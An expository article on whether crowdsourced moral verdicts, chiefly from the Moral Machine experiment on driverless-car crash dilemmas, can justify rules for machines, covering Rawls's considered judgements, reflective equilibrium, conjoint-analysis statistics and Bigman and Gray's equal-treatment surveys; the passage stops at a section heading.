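# Crowdsourced moral intuitions as inputs to AI rules: the Moral Machine and related cases

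## What a survey of moral verdicts could contribute to AI rules

Crowdsourced moral intuitions are judgements of right and wrong, made without conscious reasoning, that researchers collect online from very large numbers of people. A verdict is one respondent's answer to one dilemma. Some researchers have proposed building rules for machines from these verdicts, such as rules about whom a driverless car should spare or which patient should get a kidney. The best-known collection comes from the Moral Machine, a website on which researchers asked millions of people about unavoidable car crashes. Philosophers disagree about what the rules should be, and the internet has made it inexpensive to survey the public.

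In a typical dilemma, the brakes of a driverless car fail just before a pedestrian crossing. The car will kill a boy if it stays in its lane and an elderly man if it swerves. Suppose a million people answer, and 700,000 of them say the car should swerve. If the million were a random sample of some population, the margin of error would be about a tenth of a percentage point. A rule-maker would then know almost exactly how that population divides, but she would still have to decide what to use the figure for.

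The dilemma comes from the trolley problem, which the British philosopher Philippa Foot introduced in 1967. The driver of a runaway tram can only choose between two tracks, with five men working on one and one man on the other. Most people say he should steer towards the one. Foot compared this with the case of a judge who can save five hostages from a mob only by framing an innocent man and having him executed. This would also sacrifice one person to save five, yet it strikes most people as wrong. Philosophers have used such pairs to look for a principle that explains the difference, and for that purpose it hardly matters how many people give each answer. The car version, by contrast, is used to count those answers. It also moves the decision from the driver to a programmer. Savulescu, Gyngell and Kahane (2021), in *Collective Reflective Equilibrium in Practice (CREP) and controversial novel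 technologies*, point out that the programmer has to assign values in advance to whole classes of things that the car may meet, rather than pull a lever in an emergency.

### Forecast, evidence or vote

A rule-maker could treat the survey answers as a forecast of what the public will accept, as evidence of what is right, or as votes that make a rule legitimate, and each use requires different data.

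A survey used to forecast behaviour needs to ask the people who will buy the cars and walk in front of them about choices close to those they will face, and the answers need some check against what people then do. Approval alone is a poor guide to behaviour. Savulescu and colleagues cite an earlier survey by the Moral Machine's researchers, with about 2,000 responses, in which 76 per cent preferred cars that save the most lives. But on a scale from 1 to 100, respondents rated their willingness to buy a car that protects its own passengers at 50, against 19 for a car that would sacrifice them. They also said they would be less likely to buy a driverless car if the government required cars to be programmed to save the most lives.

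Even willingness to buy is only a stated intention, which may not match what people do. In a medical example from the same article, fewer than 45 per cent of pregnant women in surveys say they would end the pregnancy after a diagnosis of Down syndrome, while over 90 per cent of women who receive the diagnosis do so. Part of that gap may come from who chooses to take the test. There is no standard correction for such mismatches because they can run in either direction. The car buyers were less willing to sacrifice themselves than their principles implied, but studies with virtual reality and with real decisions about animals suggest that people are readier to sacrifice a few for the many than their answers to hypothetical dilemmas indicate.

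Survey answers are evidence of what is right only if the respondents are in a position to get it right. Savulescu and colleagues take the view, common among moral philosophers, that an intuition about a case can support a moral claim, much as an eyewitness report can support a claim about an accident. Agreement across cultures strengthens that support, but it is lost if the intuition turns out to come from prejudice or bias. The utilitarian philosopher Peter Singer rejects this view because he thinks our intuitions about cases probably derive from discarded religions and from customs that helped past groups survive. Anyone who sides with Savulescu and colleagues needs verdicts from people who knew the facts, had no stake in the answer, and were not swayed by the wording of the question. A hundred such answers may be better evidence than a million careless ones, because averaging cancels errors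 that differ from person to person but not errors that respondents share.

A vote needs an electorate, though it does not have to be accurate. The electorate consists of the people the rule will bind, who each have an equal say and know that they are deciding something and how the votes will be counted. Visitors to a website are not an electorate. A student in São Paulo who plays the game has no right to decide German traffic law and no reason to think that she is making law. Savulescu and colleagues make a more modest claim, that in a liberal democracy a policy's agreement with public preferences is a *pro tanto* reason for it, meaning one that other reasons can outweigh. They also note that a law without public support can be legitimate if the public had a part in making it, for instance by electing the legislators.

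A survey that is useful for one of these purposes is not necessarily useful for the others. Suppose a fifth of respondents always save the victim who looks most like themselves. Someone forecasting public reaction must keep their answers, because these people will buy cars and complain about them. Someone counting votes must also keep them, because citizens don't lose their votes for having bad reasons, though a constitution may forbid the result. Someone who wants evidence of what is right should discard the answers, but this would spoil the data for the other two uses.

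### The gap between preference and justification

The fact that 70 per cent of people would spare the boy does not by itself show that cars *ought* to spare him. That conclusion needs a further premise, such as that a rule which flouts public opinion will fail, that people tend to judge such cases rightly, or that the people bound by a rule are entitled to choose it. More answers to the dilemma would not establish any of these premises.

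A preference can be both strong and plainly wrong. The Moral Machine's designers did not ask players whether they would rather save members of their own ethnic group. In smaller studies with trolley dilemmas, however, many people put compatriots before foreigners, and some discriminated by race, social class or disability. Savulescu and colleagues say that policymakers should ignore a preference for one's own ethnic group however strong it is. If so, strength alone doesn't justify more respectable preferences either. Nor does wide agreement show that a view is right, since the belief that women should be subordinate to men was once close to universal.

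The philosopher John Harris concludes that the Moral Machine's data are useless for policy and that moral theory should guide it instead. Savulescu and colleagues answer that there is no agreed theory to program. In the trolley case, utilitarians require diverting the trolley onto one man to save five, while some deontologists, who hold that certain acts are wrong whatever good they do, forbid it. A strict egalitarian should presumably toss a coin, which gives all six people the same chance of survival. The theories also rely on intuitions about cases, and these are the intuitions of a small number of philosophers whose lives are hardly typical. This reply shows that moral theory cannot easily do without intuitions, but it leaves open which of them to trust.

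### Considered judgements

In *Outline of a Decision Procedure for Ethics* (1951), the American philosopher John Rawls gave the most influential answer to the question of whose moral judgements, and which of them, are fit to support a principle. Rawls's competent judge has at least normal intelligence, knows the ordinary facts about the world and the particular facts of the case, looks for reasons on both sides, tries to allow for his own prejudices, and can weigh each of the conflicting interests as carefully as if it were his own. Rawls deliberately avoids defining competence by the answers a person gives, because he wants to use those answers to support principles and the argument would otherwise be circular. For the same reason, a researcher cannot drop survey respondents merely for answering wrongly and then cite the rest as evidence for the right answer.

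Seven more conditions concern the judgement itself. They matter to people who use verdicts as evidence, but not to those who use them to make forecasts or count them as votes. An anonymous response to a picture of a car crash does well on three of the seven.

The judge must be safe from the consequences of his decision, and nobody punishes a player for choosing the boy. He must also not stand to gain in any immediate, personal way. A player gains nothing, although the car-buying answers show that this changes when people imagine themselves as the passenger. The judgement must also be intuitive, meaning that the judge did not reach it by consciously applying an ethical principle, because a judgement deduced from a principle cannot be used to test it. Here the untrained public has an advantage over philosophers. *Reflective equilibrium* (Baderin 2017) borrows a comparison between such people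 and the independent coders who classify observations in an experiment without knowing what it is meant to prove. But a player who decides in advance always to save the larger group breaks this condition, and we cannot tell from a click whether he has done so.

A player's choice in the Moral Machine fails two of Rawls's conditions outright. First, he admits only judgments about actual conflicts of interest, not hypothetical ones, and prefers the kinds likely to arise in ordinary life because people have had occasion to reflect on them. Second, he requires a careful inquiry into the facts beforehand, with a fair chance for everyone concerned to state their side. The game gives players nothing to investigate and nobody to hear from. Players do know all the facts, because the designers stipulate them, but the designers can do this only by leaving out the uncertainty a real car has to handle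 about who is in the road and who will be hurt.

A click doesn't show whether a judgement meets the remaining two conditions, certitude and stability. The judge must feel sure, and competent judges must generally give the same judgement on similar cases at other times and places. Rawls imagines a case in which a third of judges decide one way, a third decide the other way, and a third can't decide. None of their judgements then counts as considered. The Moral Machine made players choose between two outcomes and gave them no way to abstain, which hides any such undecided group. Suppose 40 per cent of players firmly favour the boy, 20 per cent firmly favour the old man, and 40 per cent have no idea and click at random. The tally would be about 60 to 40 for the boy, even though only a minority of players firmly favour him.

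Rawls returned to the subject in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). Carl Knight's *Reflective Equilibrium*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, summarises the later conditions as the ability, the opportunity and the desire to decide rightly. The person judging should be reasonably well informed, be neither scared nor upset, and have nothing to gain or lose. Rawls also allows us to discard judgements that we make with hesitation. Knight's summary does not include the ban on hypothetical cases. Without that ban, the most obvious objection to trolley surveys no longer applies, but the doubts about respondents' information and confidence remain.

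Some philosophers think even the shorter list filters out too much. *What Is Reflective Equilibrium?* (2007), a Harvard course handout, raises the possibility that people recognize gross wrongs better when outraged than when calm. If so, a survey that discards angry answers may lose some of its best evidence. Baderin is more hopeful about surveys than a click alone would justify, because researchers have checks that a philosopher inspecting her own state of mind lacks. They can control the setting in which people answer, add questions that weed out the inattentive, and look for suspicious patterns, such as answers that vary with social class, which may point to self-interest.

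### Reflective equilibrium, narrow and wide

A considered judgement is still only a starting point. Reflective equilibrium is the state in which a person's judgements about cases fit her general principles, and the term also names the method that aims at this state. *What Is Reflective Equilibrium?* describes the method in five steps: start with your initial judgements, filter them, propose principles that would yield the ones that are left, revise either the judgements or the principles wherever they conflict, and repeat the revision until no conflict remains.

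Someone might begin with the principle that one should always save the greater number. This fits her verdict on the tram, but it also implies that Foot's judge should execute the innocent man. She is far surer that the execution is wrong than she is of her principle, so she amends the principle to rule out using someone's death as the means of saving others. Later, in a crash dilemma, she spares one surgeon rather than two homeless men, which conflicts with the amended principle. This time she re-examines her verdict, sees that she was ranking people by their jobs, and gives the verdict up.

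Rawls described this second kind of adjustment in *Outline of a Decision Procedure for Ethics*. People often blame others for character traits they could not have changed by choice, and many withdraw the blame when someone points out that it conflicts with a rule they accept. Rawls thought it desirable, though not essential, to find out what had misled them, such as a factual mistake or a narrow bias.

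So far the equilibrium is narrow, because the woman has mostly tidied views she already held. If she had grown up among people who rank lives by occupation, and seen nothing wrong with it, she might have written that ranking into her principle and reached equilibrium just as well. To reach wide reflective equilibrium, she must also consider rival principles and the arguments for them, including the egalitarian's case for tossing a coin.

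In a 1979 article that set out what became the standard version, Norman Daniels described the wide method as a search for coherence among three sets of beliefs: considered judgements, principles, and background theories, such as those about personal identity or the role of morality in society. He added that the background theories must draw some of their support from judgements other than those that support the principles. If a person defends sparing the young by a theory of fair shares of life, but accepts the theory only because it implies sparing the young, it gives her no further reason to spare them.

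Critics doubt that coherence is worth much. Richard Brandt objected that nobody has shown why a person's initial confidence in a judgement should correspond to its credibility, so a perfectly coherent outlook could still be fiction. Defenders reply, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, that the justification comes from the process, in which a person can learn that a judgement has a disreputable source and revise it. Singer retorts that a method that can absorb every criticism is close to vacuous, and T. M. Scanlon, who defends the method, concedes that the charge is largely correct. For crowd data, Brandt's objection is strongest against the narrow version. A prejudice that all the respondents share will be consistent with any principle that someone derives from their answers, whereas the wide version at least requires that person to consider arguments against the prejudice.

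Most accounts of reflective equilibrium describe one person thinking, and a million respondents will not reach a single equilibrium by answering a survey. Baderin proposes that the public supply verdicts on cases, while the philosopher supplies the principles and adjusts verdicts and principles to fit each other. Savulescu and colleagues suggest that policymakers could do the adjusting instead. Baderin treats reflective equilibrium as a way of finding moral truth and sets its democratic uses aside, so her argument supports using public verdicts as evidence but gives them no authority as votes. Where the public disagrees, she would start from the majority's verdict and give it less weight the wider the disagreement. With 700,000 answers for the boy and 300,000 against, the majority's verdict would carry less weight than a unanimous one, and a plausible principle of equal treatment could still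 overturn it.

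## The Moral Machine experiment and what it measured

The Moral Machine grew out of surveys in which people approved of cars that sacrifice their passengers but did not want to own one. *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles* (Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan, 2015) reports six such surveys, run between June and November 2015, and was published in *Science* the following year. The respondents were US residents who earned 25 cents each on Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks.

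The 76 per cent approval came from the first survey, in which 182 people considered a car that must kill either its one passenger or ten pedestrians. Another survey varied the number of pedestrians from one to a hundred. Only 23 per cent approved of killing the passenger to save a single pedestrian, and approval rose with the number of pedestrians saved.

The gap between approving and buying is clearest in the fourth survey, where respondents divided 100 points among several algorithms three times, according to how moral each one was, how comfortable they would be with other people's cars using it, and how likely they were to buy a car that used it. An algorithm that kills its own passenger to save ten people received a median of 50 points for morality and 50 for other people's cars, but only 33 for purchase. Bonnefon and colleagues call this a social dilemma because everyone is safer if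 all cars save the most lives, but each buyer would rather have other people ride in the cars that might sacrifice their passengers.

Governments usually solve such problems with a law. In the last survey, however, respondents rated their likelihood of buying a self-driving car at a median of 21 out of 100 with such a law and 59 without it. A law meant to save lives could therefore lead to more deaths if it keeps people in ordinary cars that crash more often. Bonnefon and colleagues caution that they surveyed the public when the issue was very new and that opinion may shift.

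These surveys changed one or two details at a time, but a car might have to account for a dozen. A dozen details combine into millions of possible crashes, too many to test with a few hundred paid respondents. The three researchers decided to build a website instead. According to *Inside the Moral Machine*, its design was "engineered to encourage sharing, and modeled on personality quizzes". This design attracted millions of players and determined what kind of people they were.

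### How the website worked

*The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) analysed the Moral Machine website's first eighteen months, from 23 June 2016 to 20 December 2017. In that time, about 2.3 million people in 233 countries and territories made 39.61 million decisions, using the site in ten languages.

A Moral Machine session has 13 dilemmas. In each one, a driverless car's brakes fail, and two pictures show what will happen if it stays on course and if it swerves. Either outcome kills one group of one to five characters and spares the other. The player answers the question "What should the self-driving car do?" by clicking on one of the pictures. Researchers call this a forced choice because players can neither abstain nor treat both sides alike. A written description of the victims appears only if the player clicks a button.

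The dilemmas use 20 characters, including a baby in a stroller, a pregnant woman, a homeless person, a criminal, a dog and a cat. One dilemma in each session is completely random. The other twelve test six factors, with two dilemmas for each: species, number, age, gender, fitness and social status. Three more factors vary at random in every dilemma: whether the car has to swerve to spare a given group, whether one of the groups is inside the car, and whether the pedestrians are crossing legally. The site can generate about 26 million dilemmas of this kind. Researchers distinguish personal features, which describe the potential victims (such as their age, gender or status), from structural features, which describe the situation (such as how many people are in danger or whether the car must swerve).

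How the site builds each dilemma affects what the results mean. Age dilemmas can pit a boy against an elderly man, a boy against an ordinary adult, or an ordinary adult against an elderly one. "Sparing the young" in the results therefore means sparing the younger side, which is sometimes an adult. For status, the designers sorted characters by what they took to be common perceptions of social value, which they say they do not endorse. They put homeless people and criminals at the bottom, and executives, doctors and pregnant women at the top. The published status result compares only homeless people with executives.

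The number dilemmas are even narrower, because one side is a copy of the other with up to four characters added, and the added characters can be pets. A player who spares the larger group shows only that she thinks additional deaths are worse. Her choice doesn't show whether she thinks two elderly people should die to save one child, which is the kind of trade-off a rule for cars would have to settle.

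At the end of a session, players see which character they spared most and how their priorities compare with the average, and can share this summary with friends. From October 2016 they could also fill in an optional survey about themselves, and Awad and colleagues analysed the answers of the 492,921 people who did. The survey included sliders to show how much each factor mattered, but the researchers did not use these answers in 2018 and did not publish them until 2020.

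The game continued after the study. MIT Media Lab's *Moral Machine* page still describes it in the present tense and invites people to play. A page on Rahwan's website, *Moral Machine (2018-2020)*, gives a total of over 100 million decisions, so the study's famous results are based on less than half of the decisions the site has collected.

### From clicks to a number

Awad and colleagues turned the clicks into preferences by conjoint analysis, a survey method that varies many features of the options at random and estimates how much each feature sways the choice. The estimate is the average marginal component effect, or AMCE. It is the change in the probability that people choose an option when one feature changes, averaged over all the other features. For age, the formula is:

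AMCE = Σₛ [P(spared | younger, s) − P(spared | older, s)] × w(s)

Here *s* is one combination of the other features, such as crossing on a red light and being hit unless the car swerves. P(spared | younger, s) is the proportion of younger groups that players spare in that combination, and P(spared | older, s) is the proportion for older groups. Their difference is the effect of age in that combination. The weight w(s) determines how much the combination counts, and Σₛ adds up the weighted differences. Because the site assigns the other features at random, younger groups are no more likely than older ones to be crossing legally or to be in the car's path, so these features cannot explain the difference.

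The published figure for age, 0.49, is the difference between the proportion of age dilemmas in which players spared the younger side and the proportion in which they spared the older side. Players spare exactly one side in each dilemma, so the two proportions must add up to 1. Players therefore spared the younger side in (1 + 0.49) / 2, or about 74.5 per cent, of these dilemmas and the older side in the other 25.5 per cent. The smallest figure, 0.06 for staying on course rather than swerving, corresponds to a split of 53 to 47.

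The size of an AMCE depends on which contests the researchers include. In the main data, younger characters always faced older ones. The site later added some dilemmas between groups of the same kind, such as children against children, but Awad and colleagues left these out. They estimate that including them with equal weight would halve the figures for age, gender, fitness, status and species. When both groups are children, players always spare one of the two, so the rate for children is 50 per cent. Averaging that with the 74.5 per cent from contests against older characters gives 62.25 per cent for the young, and the same calculation raises the old from 25.5 to 37.75 per cent. The difference falls from 0.49 to 0.245, even though players' preferences are the same. The added dilemmas would also increase the figures for crossing legally, swerving and being a passenger. Whether age appears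 to matter more to people than obeying the law therefore depends partly on how the designers paired the characters.

The weights are also a choice. *Conjoint Analysis with Population Data* (de la Cuesta, Egami and Imai, 2019) calls them the "marginalizing distribution", and changing them can change the AMCE whenever the effect of one feature depends on another. The Moral Machine showed crossings without signals more often than crossings with them, so Awad and colleagues gave equal weight to legal crossings, illegal crossings and crossings without signals. This corrects the imbalance in the design, but it doesn't make the average resemble real traffic, where nobody has counted how often a crash would involve each kind of crossing.

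"The Moral Machine Experiment" also tested whether the format had influenced the answers. The average marginal component effects (AMCEs) were nearly the same for the first and thirteenth dilemmas of a session, and for pictures on the left and right. They were larger among players who opened the written descriptions, which suggests that some of the other players had misread the pictures and made the measured effects smaller.

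### Why an average is not a majority

An average marginal component effect (AMCE) can be positive even when most people hold the opposite preference. Abramson, Kocak and Magazinnik (2022) show in *What Do We Learn about Voter Preferences from Conjoint Experiments?* that this can happen even if every respondent answers rationally. They studied voters choosing between candidates, but the same problem applies to Moral Machine players choosing between victims.

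Suppose five people play a simplified game. In each dilemma, they must spare either a young group or an old one, and three situations are equally common: only the young are crossing legally, only the old are, or there is no signal. Three of the players care most about the law and always spare the group that is obeying it. When there is no signal, they spare the old out of respect. The other two players always spare the young.

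| Situation | Three players spare | Two players spare |
|---|---|---|
| Only the young cross legally | the young | the young |
| Only the old cross legally | the old | the young |
| No signal | the old | the young |

Each of the three law-minded players spares the young in one situation out of three and the old in the other two, a difference of −1/3. The remaining two players always spare the young, a difference of +1. The AMCE for youth is the average of these differences over all five players, (3 × −1/3 + 2 × 1) / 5 = 0.2. A researcher would report that players prefer to spare the young, and they do so in 60 per cent of dilemmas. But if the five voted on whom to spare when the groups differ only in age, the old would win by three votes to two.

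The result also depends on how often the researcher shows each situation. If 80 per cent of the dilemmas had no signal and the other two situations made up 10 per cent each, the law-minded players would spare the young only a tenth of the time. Their difference would be −0.8, and the AMCE would fall to (3 × −0.8 + 2 × 1) / 5 = −0.08, so the five players would appear to favour the old even though their opinions had not changed.

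*Using Conjoint Experiments to Analyze Election Outcomes* defends the AMCE as a meaningful way to aggregate many people's answers into one collective answer, because it combines the direction of people's preferences with their strength. It resembles the Borda count, in which voters rank the options and an option earns more points the higher they rank it. The defence is persuasive if the aim is to forecast how people will react to crashes, because real victims nearly always differ in more than one way. It is less persuasive if the answers are supposed to be votes, because the two players in the example prevail by considering only one attribute, and elections don't normally give people extra votes for doing that.

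How much this matters for the real results depends on the size of the figure. If 49 per cent of players always spared the younger side, while the other 51 per cent hardly ever let age decide but leaned slightly towards the old when all else was equal, the AMCE would be very close to 0.49 even though a bare majority favoured the old. Such an extreme split is far-fetched. The preference for staying on course is more doubtful. Awad and colleagues mention that some players may have followed a rule such as always letting the car go straight on. If 6 per cent of players did that and everyone else was indifferent to swerving, the AMCE would be exactly 0.06, and only about one player in seventeen would have a preference for inaction. The individual answers are public, so anyone can look for such patterns, although a session contains only two age dilemmas, too few to show much about any one player's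 view of age.

### What players preferred

The three strongest preferences worldwide were for sparing humans over pets, more characters over fewer, and the younger over the older. Weaker preferences followed, in descending order, for sparing people crossing legally over people crossing illegally, executives over the homeless, the fit over the large, women over men, and pedestrians over passengers, and for staying on course over swerving. Awad and colleagues suggest that the top three could be "essential building blocks for machine ethics", or at least topics that policymakers should consider. A German ethics commission had already considered age in 2017 and rejected any distinction based on it.

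The researchers also ranked individual characters, using the completely random dilemmas in which a character stood alone on one side. They compared how often players spared each character with how often they spared a lone ordinary adult man or woman. Players were most likely to spare the baby, the girl, the boy and the pregnant woman. They were 15 percentage points more likely to spare a girl than an adult, and 16 points less likely to spare a cat. These differences look small beside the 0.49 for age, probably because the other side could have up to five characters of any kind, and their number often mattered more than who the lone character was.

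On average, players were less willing to spare the criminal than the dog, even though they knew nothing about him except the label. The comparison is indirect, because the ranking measures both against an ordinary adult, and the players who sacrificed the criminal may not be the ones who saved the dog. Even so, the finding is hard to reconcile with the strongest preference in the study, which was for sparing humans over animals. The website does not prompt players to notice this conflict, but someone who held both views and was looking for reflective equilibrium would have to give one up or find a reason why committing a crime should remove a person's priority over animals.

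### Three groups of countries

A worldwide average can also hide differences between countries. Awad and colleagues calculated the nine AMCEs separately for each of the 130 countries that had at least 100 players. They rescaled the figures so that each factor counted equally, and let an algorithm group the countries whose nine figures were most alike. Three large clusters emerged:

- The Western cluster contains North America and much of Europe.
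- The Eastern cluster contains Japan, Taiwan and other East Asian countries, together with Islamic countries such as Indonesia, Pakistan and Saudi Arabia.
- The Southern cluster contains Latin America, France, and a number of territories that France once governed.

Players in the Eastern cluster showed much weaker preferences for sparing the young and people of higher status than players elsewhere, while players in the Southern cluster showed stronger ones. Southern players also favoured women and fit people more strongly, and humans over pets less strongly. The three clusters agreed most closely on sparing people who cross legally and on sparing pedestrians over passengers, though the pedestrian preference was weak everywhere.

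These are differences of degree. In the researchers' charts, the age figure ranges from roughly 0.4 in some countries to 0.6 in others, which means players spared the younger side about 70 per cent of the time at the low end and about 80 per cent at the high end. A government in the Eastern cluster that asked its public about age would get the same answer as one in Latin America, but by a smaller majority.

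The more a country's answers to the World Values Survey, a long-running international poll, differ from those of the United States, the more its players tend to differ from Americans in the game. The correlation is 0.49, on a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. The clusters stayed much the same when the researchers excluded players who had read the written descriptions, so translation is unlikely to have produced them.

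Several national statistics correlate with players' preferences. People in individualistic countries, where the culture stresses personal freedom over group membership, had a stronger preference for saving more characters (a correlation of 0.50) and for saving the young (0.43). Players were less inclined to spare people crossing illegally in countries with a stronger rule of law, as the World Bank measures it (0.30), and in richer countries (0.34). The more unequal a country's incomes, the more its players favoured executives over the homeless (0.41, across 98 countries).

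### Where the preference for executives comes from

The link with inequality bears on whether these verdicts could be evidence of what is right. Income inequality is no reason to think that an executive's life is worth more than a homeless person's. If living with inequality makes people more likely to say it is, their verdict reflects their surroundings and should carry little weight as evidence. But a correlation between countries can't establish that inequality has this effect, and Awad and colleagues offer three explanations for it.

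One explanation is that people who encounter inequality every day absorb it into their moral preferences, like the woman in the earlier example who grew up among people who rank lives by occupation. The grounds for discounting the verdict are strongest in this case. Alternatively, a country's attitude to equality may shape both how much inequality it tolerates and how its people play the game. The verdicts would then express a value shared across the society, which would make them a better predictor of what its citizens will accept, but no better as evidence of what is right.

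The third explanation, which appears only in the supplementary information, is that the website attracted too many well-off players, especially in unequal countries. These are also the people most likely to buy driverless cars early, and the researchers warn that such cars could protect their wealthy owners at other people's expense. If this explanation is right, the figures for unequal countries reflect the countries themselves less than who had the time and the internet connection to play, and the players' verdicts may fail Rawls's test that a judge must not stand to gain.

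In Awad and colleagues' analysis of individuals, a player's income, like the other personal characteristics, made no sizeable difference to the answers, so having too many rich players should not change a country's result by much. But the analysis pooled players from all over the world, and income might matter more within very unequal countries than in the pooled data.

None of the three explains why the preference exists. The charts show a figure of around 0.2 even in the countries that favoured executives least, which means players there spared the executives about 60 per cent of the time. The strength of the preference is associated with inequality, but the more equal countries have it too.

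A correlation with national conditions discredits some preferences more than others. People in countries with a stronger rule of law judged pedestrians who cross on red more severely. Awad and colleagues suggest that people in countries with weak institutions are used to seeing others break rules and go unpunished. But where signals work and everyone relies on them, a pedestrian who ignores a red light may be more responsible for the danger than one who does so where the lights are often broken. If so, national conditions help justify the severity as well as cause it. A country's income distribution gives no comparable reason to value its executives' lives more or less highly.

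### Who played

The players selected themselves. They came because a friend had shared a result or they had read about the site, and they left when they liked. About 70 per cent of those who gave details about themselves were men, and most were in their twenties or thirties and had been to college. Some countries, including the United States, Russia, Canada, Germany and France, contributed many more players than others.

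The main results draw on 35 million decisions, so their random error is too small to show on a chart, but a large sample does not correct for an unusual set of players. Awad and colleagues tried to measure the resulting bias for the United States by post-stratification, which reweights a sample to match the population. They divided American players into 300 categories by age, gender, income and education, and compared each category's share of players with its share of the population in census data. If young, well-paid male graduates made up 8 per cent of the players but 2 per cent of the population, for instance, each of their answers would get a weight of one quarter. Twenty categories had no players and were left out, but these covered less than 4 per cent of the population.

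After the reweighting, the direction and order of the preferences stayed the same, except for the weak preference for pedestrians over passengers. This fits the finding that no preference reversed when the researchers compared men with women, older players with younger, or religious players with non-religious ones. Women favoured female characters more than men did, for example, but men favoured them too.

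The check has a limitation that its designers acknowledge. It assumes that a 60-year-old woman who played the game would answer like one who did not, but the fact that only one of them played suggests that they differ. Someone who finds it offensive to choose between an executive and a homeless man may quit after the first such dilemma or never start, and weighting the responses by age or income cannot correct for those missing answers. The researchers would also have to repeat the check for the other 129 countries.

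Even perfect samples from every country would leave the question of how to combine them. Awad and colleagues consider giving every country equal weight, which would make Luxembourg count as much as China, or weighting by population, which would let a few very large countries dominate. They say that each option is both justifiable and open to criticism, and they leave the countries in the proportions in which people happened to visit. That may do for a description of the players. For a vote it would be indefensible, since a country's influence would depend on how far the link had spread there. (Some of the same researchers also helped to build a voting system from the site's answers.)

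Awad and colleagues defend their sample mainly by saying it represents people who use the internet, like technology and will probably adopt driverless cars early. The earlier surveys give this some support, because younger respondents and men were consistently more enthusiastic about such cars. But the people the cars might hit matter too, including elderly and homeless people, who are unlikely to have taken part in large numbers.

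Players also face a different decision from buyers, because they judge as outside observers and are not asked to imagine themselves or their relatives in the car. The researchers justify this by citing their earlier finding that family ties had no strong effect on moral preferences. That holds for moral approval, which fell when respondents imagined a relative beside them but stayed above the midpoint of the scale, but it does not hold for willingness to buy. The rating of 19 out of 100 for buying a self-sacrificing car came from the survey in which respondents imagined a family member dying with them.

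In their 2018 article, Awad and colleagues advise policymakers to learn what the public prefers, because people may refuse to buy driverless cars or tolerate them on the roads if the rules seem repugnant. But they say policymakers should not treat the data as conclusive evidence of what society wants, and need not follow public opinion even where it is clear. They warn that policymakers who decide against giving children priority will have to explain why and prepare for a strong backlash, which will "inevitably occur" the first time a driverless car sacrifices a child. The experiment measured which of two groups people would rather save when they had to pick one. It did not measure backlash, and someone who chose to save a child might still accept a rule that ignores age.

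## The same dilemmas with the option of treating people equally

The Moral Machine gave players no way to say that a car should ignore the victims' age or gender. The psychologists Bigman and Gray (2020) argue in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles* that its results therefore showed preferences for unequal treatment that few people hold. They ran three studies to see what people choose when a survey lets them ask for equal treatment.

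### A third answer

For their first study, in April 2019, Bigman and Gray used a survey website to recruit about 1,500 people in the United States and 1,500 in Britain who roughly matched the population in age, gender and ethnicity. After they excluded everyone who failed an attention check, 2,352 people remained. They randomly assigned 1,129 of them to a forced choice, in which a driverless car must be programmed to save one group and kill the other. The other 1,223 could also pick a third answer, such as "treat the lives of children and elderly people equally". The survey covered eight of the Moral Machine's nine factors, one per question, and left out the choice between humans and pets.

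In the forced choice between men and women, 87.7 per cent saved the women. In the group that could also choose to treat both equally, 97.9 per cent did so. Because people were assigned to the groups at random, the two groups should have held much the same opinions, so nearly everyone who saved the women would probably have preferred not to choose by gender. Equal treatment was the most common answer to seven of the eight questions, the exception being whether to save more people or fewer.

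Bigman and Gray count the forced-choice results as a replication of the Moral Machine because the preferences run in the same direction. But sparing women was one of the weakest preferences in the game, where the victims usually differed in other ways too. When gender is the only difference, even a slight preference is enough to decide the answer, so the share of people who chose to spare women, 87.7 per cent, does not measure how strong their preference was.

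The surveys also differ in that Moral Machine players judged a particular crash, while Bigman and Gray's respondents chose a general policy. This difference cannot explain the result here, although people may be more egalitarian about policies than about cases, because the forced-choice group answered the same general questions and still chose to save the women.

A more serious worry is that "treat equally" was the only answer that did not mention killing. In the second study, with 843 Americans, that answer therefore said that the car should decide whom to save and whom to kill without considering the feature in question. Most people still chose it for gender (92.6 per cent), fitness (88.8) and status (84.7). The exception was crossing on red, which, unlike gender, is something a person does. There, 53.1 per cent wanted the car to spare people who obey the law over people who break it.

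The third study asked 993 Americans which of two cars should be allowed on the road. One decided by structural features alone, and the other also considered personal features such as age and status. The first car was chosen by 89.9 per cent. This was another forced choice, but it was between two rules, which is closer to the decision a regulator faces than any crash picture. However, the second car combined several personal features, so someone who wanted cars to save children first but was appalled by ranking people by status had to accept both or reject both.

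Bigman and Gray also imagine a version of the Moral Machine that made players choose between black and white victims. The totals might well have shown a racial bias, but nobody would conclude that the public wants racist cars on the road. Bigman and Gray think the same is true of sexist, ageist and classist cars. Their example shows that people who are forced to choose can express a preference they would refuse to see enacted. The argument may not hold for age, because many people apparently don't regard age as they regard race.

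### The reply from the Moral Machine's researchers

In a reply to Bigman and Gray in the same issue of *Nature*, Awad, Dsouza and colleagues agree that how a question is asked can affect the answers. They concede that their players could not explicitly ask for equality, but point out that players could still treat people equally. Every dilemma involved at least two factors, so someone who thought age irrelevant could ignore it and decide by another factor, such as who was crossing legally. If millions of players had done this, Awad and colleagues write, age would have ranked last among the nine factors instead of third.

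That holds only if almost all the players did it. Because the published figure for age is an average, more than a million players could have ignored age without anyone noticing. The reply and the criticism are easier to reconcile for gender, because we would expect a weak average if most players ignored gender.

Awad and colleagues also question the wording of the answers in Bigman and Gray's survey. The first two describe a trade-off in which someone dies, while the third has "only positive connotations". They suggest an equally accurate wording for the third, that the car should "indiscriminately kill children and elderly people", and expect fewer people to choose it. If they are right, this is a framing effect, a change in people's answers caused by a change in wording that should make no moral difference.

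Bigman and Gray's second study, in which the third answer mentioned killing, gives this some support. On half the questions, support for equality was 16 to 27 percentage points lower than in the first study. (This range is garbled in the printed reply but clear in the accepted manuscript.) On age, it fell from 77.3 to 61.1 per cent. The wording may not explain the whole drop, though. The first study used samples that resembled the populations of two countries, while the second used American volunteers from an online marketplace, who were 35 on average, so the two groups may already have disagreed about age. On gender, support for equality was only about five points lower with the new wording.

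Plain trolley questions are also subject to such effects. The Psychonomic Society, an association of experimental psychologists, describes an experiment by Kusev and colleagues on the usual choice between saving one workman and saving five. Earlier versions had explained how to save the five. When the researchers also explained how to save the one, people became more willing to sacrifice him.

### The sliders

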